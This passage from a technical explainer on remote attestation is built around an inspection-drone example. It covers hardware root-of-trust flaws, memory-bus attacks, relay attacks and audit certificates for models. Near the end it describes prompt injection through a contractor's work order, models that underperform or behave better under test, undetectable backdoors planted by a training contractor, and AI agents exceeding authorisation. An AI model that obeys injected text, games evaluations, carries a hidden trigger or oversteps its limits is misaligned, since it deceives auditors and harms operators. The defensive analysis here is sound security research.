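| Cracked, in clear weather | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.71 | Crack |
| Cracked, under wet snow | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Sound |
| Cracked, but an attacker has changed the weight 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Sound |
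| Sound | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Sound |

In every row, the program performs two multiplications, an addition and a comparison. Only the branch after the comparison can differ, so C-FLAT would produce the same hash for the last three rows. The verifier would learn that the model's output was "sound", but not whether that output was correct or whether someone had changed a weight.

OAT could detect the changed weight if a developer marked all the weights as critical. But each check took about 2 microseconds, not counting the switch to the protected part of the processor. If the drone's 100 MB model has 50 million weights, checking them all would take about 100 seconds per photograph, while hashing them again would take 0.2 seconds.

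The path contains more information for some models. A language model produces text piece by piece, so a loop count can reveal the length of its answer. Other models use only some of their parts for each input, and the path can reveal which ones. The verifier cannot determine from either whether the answer is correct.

Path evidence is still useful for the ordinary code around the model. It could show that the flight software reported "sound" without running the vision model on any photograph. But if the model runs on a GPU, the main processor's path shows only that the processor sent work to the GPU and received a result.

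### Attesting a model's output

The power company wants to know whether a particular model examined a particular photograph and gave a particular answer. A proof of execution could support this claim if the signature covered the program, the weights, the photograph, the answer and the nonce. For example, the drone might sign 8d13 for the weights, 4c9a for the photograph and the answer "sound".

If an engineer later found a crack in that insulator, the company could use this record to find out why the drone missed it. A different weight hash would mean the drone had used the wrong model. If the weights and program were right, the company could check whether the photograph that matches 4c9a showed the right insulator.

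A model of this size would not fit on a typical microcontroller, which has about one megabyte of memory or less according to Wang and colleagues. The drone would have to run the model in a protected area of its main computer, and if the model used a GPU, the evidence would have to cover that too.

The company could also keep the photograph and rerun the model on it. This would reveal an invented answer without requiring a special processor, although small rounding differences between computers could change a score close to the threshold. The camera would need to sign the photograph, because otherwise an intruder could replace it before the drone hashed it.

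None of this evidence would reveal the mistake with the snow-covered insulator. The approved model processed the genuine photograph and output "sound", so the signed record would be correct. To find out how often the model makes such mistakes, someone has to test it on insulators whose condition is known.

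## Flaws in the hardware root and in the keys that vouch for it

When a verifier accepts the inspection drone, the verdict rests on four assumptions that the evidence cannot confirm:

- Nobody outside the chip knows the drone's UDS, 7c41.
- The DICE engine and the processor beneath it work as designed.
- Only the manufacturer can sign with the keys that endorse its drones.
- The reply comes from the drone that is asking for clearance, and not from another drone somewhere else.

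If any of these is false, every hash and signature can be correct and the verdict still wrong.

### A boot-ROM flaw that exposed the unique device secret

Oxide Computer, a server manufacturer, chose the NXP LPC55S69 microcontroller as the root of trust for its machines. The chip supports DICE, and the first instructions it runs are in read-only memory (ROM). *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* (Abbott, 2022) describes a bug that Oxide found there in December 2021.

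The ROM has an update mode that lets a connected computer install new firmware. The chip copied the start of each update into memory before checking the signature, without limiting how much it copied. An attacker could use an oversized copy to take control of the chip without a valid signature.

The UDS was still readable in this mode, so the attacker could copy it and derive the device's keys on another computer. The attacker had to either reach the update mode, for example through the chip's serial connections, or find installed software that passed updates to the same ROM routine.

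A firmware update can replace a leaked CDI but not a leaked UDS, so the manufacturer has to revoke the drone's certificate, and the operator will probably have to replace the chip. The Trusted Computing Group requires UDS values to be unrelated to one another, so each leak exposes only one drone. But an attacker can repeat the attack on every drone with the same ROM bug.

NXP confirmed that fixing the flaw required a new revision of the chip. For existing chips, Abbott recommended disabling the update mode and a related recovery mode, which means the product's designer needs another way to install firmware. Software that has to use the ROM's update routine can first check the signature with a different ROM function, which limits the risk to updates from a trusted source.

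### Trusting the DICE engine and its updates

Bugs in ROM are permanent, and chip makers may have to finish the ROM before they have settled other details, such as power settings. NXP therefore built a hardware block into the LPC55S69 that could substitute new instructions for parts of the ROM.

Abbott (2021), in *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69*, reports that NXP left a hardware block in the LPC55S69 chip undocumented and open to ordinary programs. Such a program could use the block to alter ROM routines that more privileged software relied on. In one demonstration, the altered routine for authenticating firmware images reported success for any image.

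The attacker needed code already running on the chip, and the alterations disappeared at the next reset, so they did not defeat secure boot. Developers could also prevent access with the chip's memory protection, although some leave this off on small devices. NXP said the existing hardware had no way to lock the block against further changes until a reset. According to GCVE's public vulnerability record *CVE-2021-31532* (2021), several other NXP product families had the same flaw.

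NXP shows its ROM code only to approved security laboratories. Abbott argues that open code would have exposed the patching flaw much earlier, and points out that Oxide found the update bug after NXP said the ROM had undergone a vulnerability review.

The Trusted Computing Group also allows a DICE engine that its manufacturer can update. The manufacturer can then fix bugs in the engine, but a verifier can't detect an update because nothing measures the engine. If the manufacturer replaces version 1 of the drone's engine with version 2, the CDI is still HMAC(7c41, a3f0) = 52e9, and the keys and certificates stay the same. Under the specification, an engine update should not change the CDI, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to certify every device again.

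As a result, the verifier cannot use the CDI to distinguish a repaired engine from a faulty one, or from a malicious one that copies the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group says that customers have to trust the update process. Before buying the drone, an operator should ask who can sign engine updates, whether the engine resists rollback, and whether the drone reports the engine's version in some other way.

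### EntrySign and AMD's microcode

EntrySign, a flaw in AMD's processors, is an example of an update process failing at this level. *Microcode* is the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. AMD signs its microcode updates, and the processor checks each signature before loading the update.

Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes the Google researchers who found the flaw. They explain that the processor used a type of message authentication code where it should have hashed each update before checking its signature. Someone who knows the code's key can construct a different update with the same result, and AMD's original signature will then be valid for both.

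Every processor needed the key to perform the check, so extracting it from one was enough to attack any other that used it. The researchers noticed that an old processor used an example key printed in a US government publication. AMD had reused this key across processor generations from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4.

AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a customer's confidential virtual machine even from the cloud provider, but AMD acknowledged that malicious microcode could expose or alter the data in such a machine. An attacker needs administrator access to the server, which the provider has by default.

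Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024. AMD sent customers a fix in December, and the two companies announced the flaw in February 2025. The fix uses a proper hash function and installs the corrected check before the main processor cores can load any microcode. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update cannot fully fix the problem because the complete repair needs new startup firmware from the computer's manufacturer.

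A customer can check for the fix remotely, because SEV-SNP's attestation report includes the versions of the processor's low-level firmware. This check isn't possible with a DICE engine whose version appears nowhere in the evidence. But the reported version is only as reliable as the key that signs the report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the seed for the attestation keys in AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with that seed is in much the same position as someone with a drone's UDS.

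### Attacks on the memory bus

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in memory chips outside the processor. The processor encrypts this data before sending it over the *memory bus*, the wiring that connects the processor to those chips. Researchers published three attacks in 2025 and another in 2026 that used an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

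The table also includes two Intel technologies. SGX protects a single program in an area called an *enclave*, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | Affected technology | Cost of the hardware | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
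| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestation reports and keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged attestation; less on SEV-SNP |

WireTap passively observed traffic on the bus. Its equipment came from readily available second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* says the researchers obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes.

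Battering RAM used an interposer to redirect memory accesses. It got past the software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for an earlier attack by the same team. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says maintenance staff with limited access to a server's motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

These processors encrypt a given value at a given address the same way every time, until the encryption key changes. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they mean. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this weakness as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers instead varied the encryption with every write.

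In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) link the change to Intel's effort to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. They built their interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that captures electrical signals. They also had to modify the server's operating system.

The Intel machine that was attacked had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier would have found nothing to fix. With its key, the attackers could sign reports for software running without any protection. They could also present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own.

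Neither manufacturer treated these attacks as flaws to patch. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says that physical attacks are out of scope. For Battering RAM, Intel recommends a memory integrity mode available on some newer processors, which can help against an interposer that redirects memory accesses but would not detect one that only reads memory traffic.

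Changing how the processor encrypts memory requires new hardware, so for now customers have to consider where a server is and who can open it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only individual processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation operating a machine should also endorse it.

### New attacks in 2026

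The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported the latest interposer attack in September. DDRop silently discards some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* says that software alone cannot easily fix the weakness and both manufacturers again consider the attack out of scope.

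Other attacks published in 2026 needed no physical access. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which exploits how AMD processors route memory traffic while a server starts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that malicious startup firmware could leave the routing unlocked and discard the data that sets up SEV-SNP's memory protection. The processor would still report that setup had succeeded. A malicious cloud provider could then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD released firmware updates for three processor generations.

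In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack on the same routing system, with similar results. Guarding the building doesn't help against attacks like these, because the provider that controls the building also controls the firmware.

### What carries over to a captured drone

These attacks broke the protection of virtual machines and enclaves on servers, not DICE, and the drone does not use SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. A small microcontroller may keep its secrets and working memory on one chip, which leaves no memory bus to tap.

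The drone's main computer is more exposed if it has separate memory chips. DICE does not require memory encryption, so an attacker with a probe might read a CDI or a private key while the software is using it. Moving the keys into a DICE Protection Environment on a separate security chip would keep them off the memory bus.

Physical attacks on small computers can still be difficult. For *Hello Again*, researchers built an interposer for the flash memory on a laptop's mainboard. They had to cope with high signal speeds, electrical limits and differences between manufacturers. But once such a tool exists, an attacker can reuse it on other machines of the same model.

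Servers in guarded buildings have some protection against these tools, but a drone that has come down in a field has none, and whoever finds it can work on it for weeks. The operator should therefore report a missing drone at once so that the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. If the drone turns up later, a successful attestation is not enough to justify restoring the certificate, because a thief may have copied the drone's secrets and left its software unchanged.

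### Leaked endorsement keys and revocation

The manufacturer's endorsement keys are more valuable to an attacker than the secrets of any single drone. With one of these keys, an attacker can invent a UDS on a laptop, derive a device identity key from it and sign the factory certificate. The laptop can then issue certificates with the approved measurements a3f0, 90cd and 2b77 and answer any nonce, so the verifier receives a valid certificate chain for a drone that does not exist.

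There seems to be no public case of a stolen DICE endorsement key. The closest parallel is EntrySign, in which one shared key exposed several generations of processors. A manufacturer can limit the damage from a stolen key by keeping its root key offline and using it only to certify intermediate keys, which sign the certificates for individual batches.

Suppose the manufacturer has made five hundred drones in ten batches of fifty, with one intermediate key per batch:

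| Stolen secret | What the thief can imitate | What verifiers must reject | Genuine drones affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone's UDS | That drone, running any software | That drone's certificate | 1 |
| One intermediate key | Any number of invented drones | The intermediate key's certificate | 50 |
| The root key | Any number of invented drones and batches | The root key | 500 |

A manufacturer can *revoke* a certificate so that verifiers stop accepting it before it expires. Each verifier has to download the manufacturer's revocation list regularly. If an attacker blocks the download, the verifier may go on using an old list. The list therefore needs an expiry date, after which the verifier should refuse to make decisions with it.

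When an endorsement key leaks, verifiers have to reject the key and everything it has signed, including the certificates of genuine drones. Listing the serial numbers of bad certificates is not enough, because the thief can keep making new ones. Verifiers also cannot make an exception for older certificates, because the thief can put any date on a forged one. If the stolen key is the root, every verifier also has to install a new root key, since there is no higher key to sign the revocation.

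The secrets inside the genuine drones are still safe, so the manufacturer can keep the hardware, but it must issue new certificates for the existing device identity keys, such as 18b6. This is fairly easy if the manufacturer recorded each public key at the factory and kept the record where the thief could not add entries. Without that record, it would have to examine the drones again to tell real keys from invented ones.

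The same record can help before anyone discovers a theft, because a verifier that accepts only drones on the manufacturer's list will reject a forged certificate for an unlisted drone. The list does not help against a copied UDS, because the thief's laptop uses a listed identity. A verifier might notice the copy if the same drone seems to be in two places at once.

The keys that sign reference values need similar protection. Anyone who stole one could approve the hash of malicious software, and genuine drones running that software would then pass appraisal.

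### Relayed evidence

In a *relay attack*, a compromised machine forwards the verifier's challenge to an uncompromised one and returns that machine's answer. Suppose an intruder has altered Drone A and keeps Drone C, an unaltered drone of the same model. Drone A sends the verifier's nonce to Drone C, which signs it. The signature is fresh and the measurements are correct, but they describe Drone C.

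The evidence contains Drone C's identity key, so the traffic service will refuse if it expects Drone A's key, 18b6. This check fails if the intruder registers Drone C for the flight and sends Drone A instead, because the key then matches the registration.

*Channel binding* ties the evidence to the encrypted connection that carries it. Drone C would create a key pair for the connection and sign a hash of the public key together with the nonce. The traffic service would check that its own connection uses that key. Drone A could still relay the encrypted messages but could not read or change them, provided Drone C's software kept the private key secret.

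This is useful for protecting data. The power company could bind the evidence from its rented server to the connection it sends photographs over, so that only the attested software can decrypt them. It does less for the traffic service, because Drone A can still fly while Drone C holds the clearance.

Channel binding is also difficult to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one.

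The flaw affected Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. SC Media attributes it to the protocol's focus on which software is running rather than where the server is. An IETF working group is now using formal verification, a mathematical method of checking designs, as it develops a standard.

Measuring how quickly the drone replies will not usually reveal a relay. A radio signal travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a small chip may take many milliseconds to compute a signature. Relaying to a shed 3 kilometres away would add about 20 microseconds to the round trip, far too little to notice. The traffic service could instead ask for a signed position and compare it with radar. Drone C would report its true position in the shed, unless the intruder was also sending it a false GPS signal.

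### DICE⋆, a formally verified implementation

Since bugs in the DICE engine are so hard to repair, it makes sense to look for them before production. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, in *DICE⋆*, went further in 2021 and wrote an engine and a layer 0 with mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. The proofs cover all possible inputs, which no set of tests can do. They establish the following properties:

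- **Correct results.** The engine returns success only if layer 0 is authentic and the CDI equals HMAC(UDS, H(layer 0)). Layer 0 derives its keys and certificates as specified.
- **Memory safety.** The code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use.
- **Confidentiality.** The code does not reveal secrets in its output or leave them in memory, and the UDS is inaccessible when the engine finishes.
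- **Resistance to some side channels.** An attacker cannot learn secrets from certain differences in timing or in the use of the processor's cache.
- **Unambiguous certificates.** Two different certificate contents can never produce the same encoded bytes.

The researchers wrote about 25,000 lines of code and proof, from which their tools generated about 5,000 lines of ordinary C. They compared the result with an unverified, handwritten version on an STM32H753ZI microcontroller. The verified engine and layer 0 ran in 897 milliseconds, while the handwritten ones took 1,099, and the programs were about the same size.

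The proofs treat the hardware as operations that read the UDS, lock it and erase working memory. Anyone who uses DICE⋆ on a particular chip has to check that these operations work. The listed side channels do not include power consumption, and the proofs do not cover the operating system or flight software.

DICE⋆ would not necessarily have prevented the UDS leak that Oxide found, because the bug was in the ROM's update code, which ran while the UDS was still readable. Even if a chip's DICE engine has no flaws, other code that runs before the UDS is locked can leak the secret.

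### The 2023 review of Caliptra

Caliptra's developers used an independent security review instead of a full proof. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group, whose *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes 30 person-days of work on the ROM, the first firmware layer and the main firmware. It reports 26 issues, none of them critical. Two were high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

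One of the high-risk issues was in the ROM's check of new firmware. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, so a malicious component could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image but load a malicious one. The other was in the DICE Protection Environment. Adding a new software layer could change the signing key for a different layer, so the device might sign the verifier's challenge with a key that didn't match the public key in the certificate.

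By 13 October 2023, the Caliptra team had fixed every issue except an informational one, whose risk it accepted. Developers can make such repairs in a few weeks while the ROM is still source code. Fixing the firmware-checking bug in a finished chip might have required new silicon.

The reviewers praised the choice of Rust and found only one memory error, which had a low impact. They could not inspect all of the hundreds of code blocks that switch off some of Rust's safety checks, so they concentrated on those that outside input could reach. The hardware design was mostly outside their scope.

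Kisliakov and colleagues also questioned how Caliptra started. At the time, another component of the chip had to load Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra could not measure that component first. They concluded that this component, not Caliptra, was the real root for measurements, and recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware from flash memory.

The reviewers' remaining concern was *fault injection*, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply or timing to make it skip an instruction or misread a value. Caliptra's ROM used random delays and checks for skipped functions, but these left some critical functions and all reads from memory unprotected. Someone holding a captured drone could try thousands of times until one fault succeeded. They thought software defences had limited value for this reason, and recommended circuits that detect abnormal voltage or timing.

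## What attestation proves about model behaviour

If the inspection drone's hardware is sound, no key has leaked, and the evidence covers the vision model as well as the software around it, the verifier can confirm that the drone loaded the weights with hash 8d13. The power company also wants to know whether the drone will find the cracked insulators at its substation, which can't be determined from the hash alone.

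### Four steps from evidence to conduct

To conclude from the evidence that the drone will do its job, the company has to accept four claims:

| Step | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report is genuine | Signatures, the nonce and the manufacturer's endorsement |
| 2 | The hashes match the reference values | The verifier's comparison |
| 3 | The reference values belong to the model and software that somebody evaluated | Build and release records |
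| 4 | The evaluation predicts how the drone will behave at this substation | Testing or mathematical proof |

Attestation supports only steps 1 and 2. A manufacturer's signature on a reference value shows that the manufacturer approved a file, but not that anyone tested it.

The model that a device attests to can accidentally differ from the one that was tested. Suppose a laboratory tests a drone's vision model, which has the hash 5fd2. The manufacturer then compresses the model to fit the drone's memory, which changes the hash to 8d13, and publishes 8d13 as the reference value. The drone passes attestation and the laboratory's report is accurate, but the report describes the uncompressed model. Compression often changes a model's answers slightly, so somebody has to test the compressed version too.

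The test report should therefore list the hash of every file the laboratory used. It also needs to give the settings, because the same weights miss more cracks if the operator raises the detection threshold from 0.6 to 0.7. If the results depend on a particular camera or version of the flight software, the report has to name those too.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose the laboratory gives the model 3,000 photographs, chosen independently from the kind the drone normally takes, and the model judges all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

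(1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3,000</sup> ≈ 0.001

The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on at most about 0.1% of such photographs. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

If the drone makes 10,000 decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% still allows about ten failures a day. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't rule out ten. Attestation carries this bound from the laboratory to the drone without making it any tighter. Only more trials can do that:

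| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed at 10,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.00003% | About 1 a year |

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Three thousand frames from one flight would show the same few insulators in the same light, so they would count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

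The bound is also an average over everything in the test. If one insulator in a hundred is cracked, only about 30 of the 3,000 photographs show a crack. Even if the model detects all 30, the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, so it might still miss almost one crack in ten. A company concerned mainly with missed cracks needs to know how many cracked insulators the laboratory used.

### What attestation adds to a test result

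Without attestation, the power company has a test report for one model and a drone that may contain another. The operator might have installed a cheaper model or an old one, or an intruder might have changed the weights. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 proposal for managing the identities of AI systems, warns that a software agent can likewise present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Attestation that measures the model rules out these substitutions, provided the hardware and keys it relies on are sound.

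Attestation also lets the laboratory test one copy of the model thoroughly and apply the result to all five hundred drones that report the same hashes, as long as they do similar work. If an engineer later discovers a defect, the manufacturer can use the same evidence to find every drone with that model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that has an accident. The operator could prove in court that the model driving the car at the time was the one that auditors had examined. According to the paper, such a system would also catch honest mistakes, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version.

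A good evaluation is too expensive to repeat on every device, which is a strong argument for attesting that each device runs the evaluated model. But identical models also have identical weaknesses. If a photograph misleads one drone, a second drone with the same model is unlikely to correct the mistake.

### Inputs that change the model's behaviour

The snow-covered insulator from the earlier examples is an unfamiliar input. If the laboratory's photographs included no snow, the 0.1% bound does not apply to snowy days, even though the drone's hashes are the same in any weather.

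**Adversarial images.** An attacker can also design an input to cause a mistake. Consider a very simple model that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. It reports a crack if the score is at least 0.6. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score. The total change is

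10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

A cracked insulator's score falls from 0.65 to 0.55, and the model classifies it as sound. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two pictures. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.001, so ordinary testing with noisy photographs would not reveal the problem.

Real vision models are more complicated, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial examples as widespread among classifiers. The attacker has to alter the image before it reaches the model or put a pattern on the insulator itself. Using a pattern is harder because the angle and light vary. Developers can defend against this by training the model on such images or comparing its answer with another sensor's. Sharifi and colleagues list attacks on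 a drone's perception separately from attacks on its software, and this case fits the first category because the software has not changed.

The drone's small language model receives its standing prompt, the operator's instructions and any documents it reads as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to separate instructions from information. If a contractor's work order contains a sentence telling the model to extend the route over a neighbouring property, the model may put this into the flight plan. The hashes of its weights, prompt and plug-ins would stay the same, so attestation would not detect the injected instruction.

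To manipulate the model, an attacker only has to get text into something it reads, so the best protection is to limit what the model's output can do. On a drone, for example, ordinary code could reject any flight plan that leaves the approved area. The drone can measure this code and include the measurement in its evidence.

**Different behaviour under test.** Schnabl and colleagues list models that intentionally underperform in evaluations as a problem for auditors. A model could also behave better in a test than in use, if something in the input reveals that it is being tested. The 3,000 trials would then sample only its test behaviour. The same weights produce both behaviours, so the model's hash is the same in testing and in use. Testers can make their trials more like real work, and operators can keep checking the model's results after deployment.

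In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several incidents in which their agents went beyond what the laboratories had authorised. Measuring the agents' software would probably not have detected these incidents, because the agents seem to have been running the intended models and code, though this is an inference.

### Backdoors that survive testing

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism in a model that lets somebody change the model's output on demand. Suppose the manufacturer hires a contractor to train the drone's vision model, and the contractor plants a backdoor. The model passes the manufacturer's tests, and the manufacturer signs its hash. Every successful attestation then confirms that the drone has the backdoored model.

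Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell customers a way to change a few digits of an application so that the bank always approves it. The researchers prove that such backdoors can be undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions:

| Type of model | What an inspector may examine | Assumption |
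|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Random Fourier features, a method that first passes data through random functions | The whole model and its training data | Certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard to solve |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random units | The whole model and its training data | Certain hidden patterns in random data are hard to find |

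In the construction that works for any classifier, the altered model checks for a valid digital signature hidden in tiny details of the input, such as the last bits of the pixel values, and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the attacker's private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, even by testing millions of photographs. The proof covers only inspectors who see nothing but the model's answers, and one who could look inside the model might notice the signature check.

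The constructions for the two specific types of model withstand full inspection. The contractor runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. These proofs cover much simpler models than the drone's deep network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question.

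They also discuss several defences:

- **Verified training.** The contractor proves that it ran the algorithm correctly. The manufacturer must also control the random numbers, for example by supplying them. This works if the contractor provides only computing power, but is much harder if it also designs the training.
- **Further training.** The manufacturer trains the model a little more after delivery. This may not be enough, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.
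- **Added noise.** The drone adds random noise to each photograph before the model sees it. This can disable a backdoor if the designer knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. Too much noise would make the model useless on ordinary photographs.

Attackers who can only put false labels into the training data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct any trigger rule planted this way. If a training procedure can teach a model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure to learn it.

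Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender needs full access to the model and enough examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Those examples are often hard to find and may turn up only after an attack. The result also doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because they use random numbers or weights instead of labels. For the drone's manufacturer, controlling who trains the model is therefore at least as important as measuring the finished file.

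### Certifying properties instead of files

A verifier usually cares less about an exact hash than about what the software does. Two proposals from 2004 tried to attest this directly.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) credits Haldar and colleagues with *semantic remote attestation*, which covers higher-level properties of a program. A certificate could attest, for example, that the program obeys a particular security rule, whatever its hash. In their design, a trusted virtual machine runs the program and can therefore check how it behaves. The verifier still needs ordinary attestation of the virtual machine.

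In *property-based attestation*, which Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed, a trusted outside body examines a software configuration and certifies that it has a certain property. The device then shows that its configuration has such a certificate. The verifier no longer needs a list of hashes, and the owner doesn't have to reveal the exact software. The main burden is the examination, since someone has to define the property and check every release against it. The verifier also has to trust the judgement of whoever does this.

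A property such as "the model recognises cracked insulators" is harder to define and check than "the program encrypts every message", so later work on machine learning has mostly certified measurements, such as a score on a particular test.

### Laminator

Many developers publish *model cards*, short documents that describe how they trained a model and how well it performs. Readers normally have to trust the developer's claims. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) produces signed versions of them by running the relevant computation inside an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave hashes the inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs the hashes together with a measurement of the code that ran.

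| Certificate | What it states | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The training data with this hash has this proportion of, for example, women and men | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | This procedure produced this model from this dataset | Up to 0.32% |
| Accuracy | The model with this hash achieved this score on the test data with this hash | Up to 0.35% |
| Single answer | This model gave this output for this input | 39% to 3,955% |

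The percentages compare Laminator with the same work in an enclave without certificates. The 3,955% is for a tiny model that answers in less than a millisecond, while producing the certificate takes about 30 milliseconds. The enclave can instead attest a signing key once and use it for every answer, which reduces the range to 17% to 117%. It can also certify answers in batches. The largest model tested had 14.7 million weights, so the tests do not show the overhead for a large language model.

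The accuracy certificate is especially useful for step 3 because it ties a score to the hash of the model that received it. The power company can combine this certificate with one for a single answer to confirm that the model that assessed an insulator is the one with the published score.

The company still has to decide whether the test was adequate. Laminator leaves this to outside bodies, which can certify that a dataset is suitable for a particular task. If the drone's manufacturer tested the model only on photographs taken in clear weather, a genuine certificate for 99% accuracy would not show how the model performs in snow.

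Duddu and colleagues say that attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but not that it was correct. They give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model reveals about any one person in its data. A certificate can show that the developer ran code for this method, but the code may contain a mistake. The certificates also depend on the enclave's security. A developer with an SGX key like the one the WireTap researchers extracted could sign any score.

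### Attestable Audits

A developer may refuse to give an auditor its weights, while the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer cannot train on them. Schnabl and colleagues address both concerns by having the two parties send their files, encrypted, to a protected virtual machine. The process has three stages:

1. If necessary, the developer has the machine compress the model. The machine signs a record that links the hashes of the original and compressed versions.
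2. The machine runs the auditor's code and questions on the model. It publishes a certificate with the hashes of the model and the audit, and the score.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, another protected machine checks that it has loaded the audited model. It returns the answer with a certificate that links the model, prompt, answer and audit score.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's protected virtual machines. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which cover exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations. They compared the prototype with the same model on an ordinary processor and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

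| Result | Protected machine | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The protected machine cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the ordinary processor's price, not the protected machine's. Most of the expense comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a protected GPU to cost as little as five times the price of an ordinary one.

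The system prevents a developer from publishing one model's score and serving another model. The audit is less convincing when it tests a compressed version of the deployed model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use the compression record to show that the audit is a valid approximation. But the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on the exam questions, partly because the GPU run could process longer texts. A company that needs to know how the full model behaves should ask for an audit of that model.

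The certificate records a poor score as reliably as a good one. Even if the model had made no mistakes on 500 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would still be about 0.6%.

### When a hash can carry a behavioural guarantee

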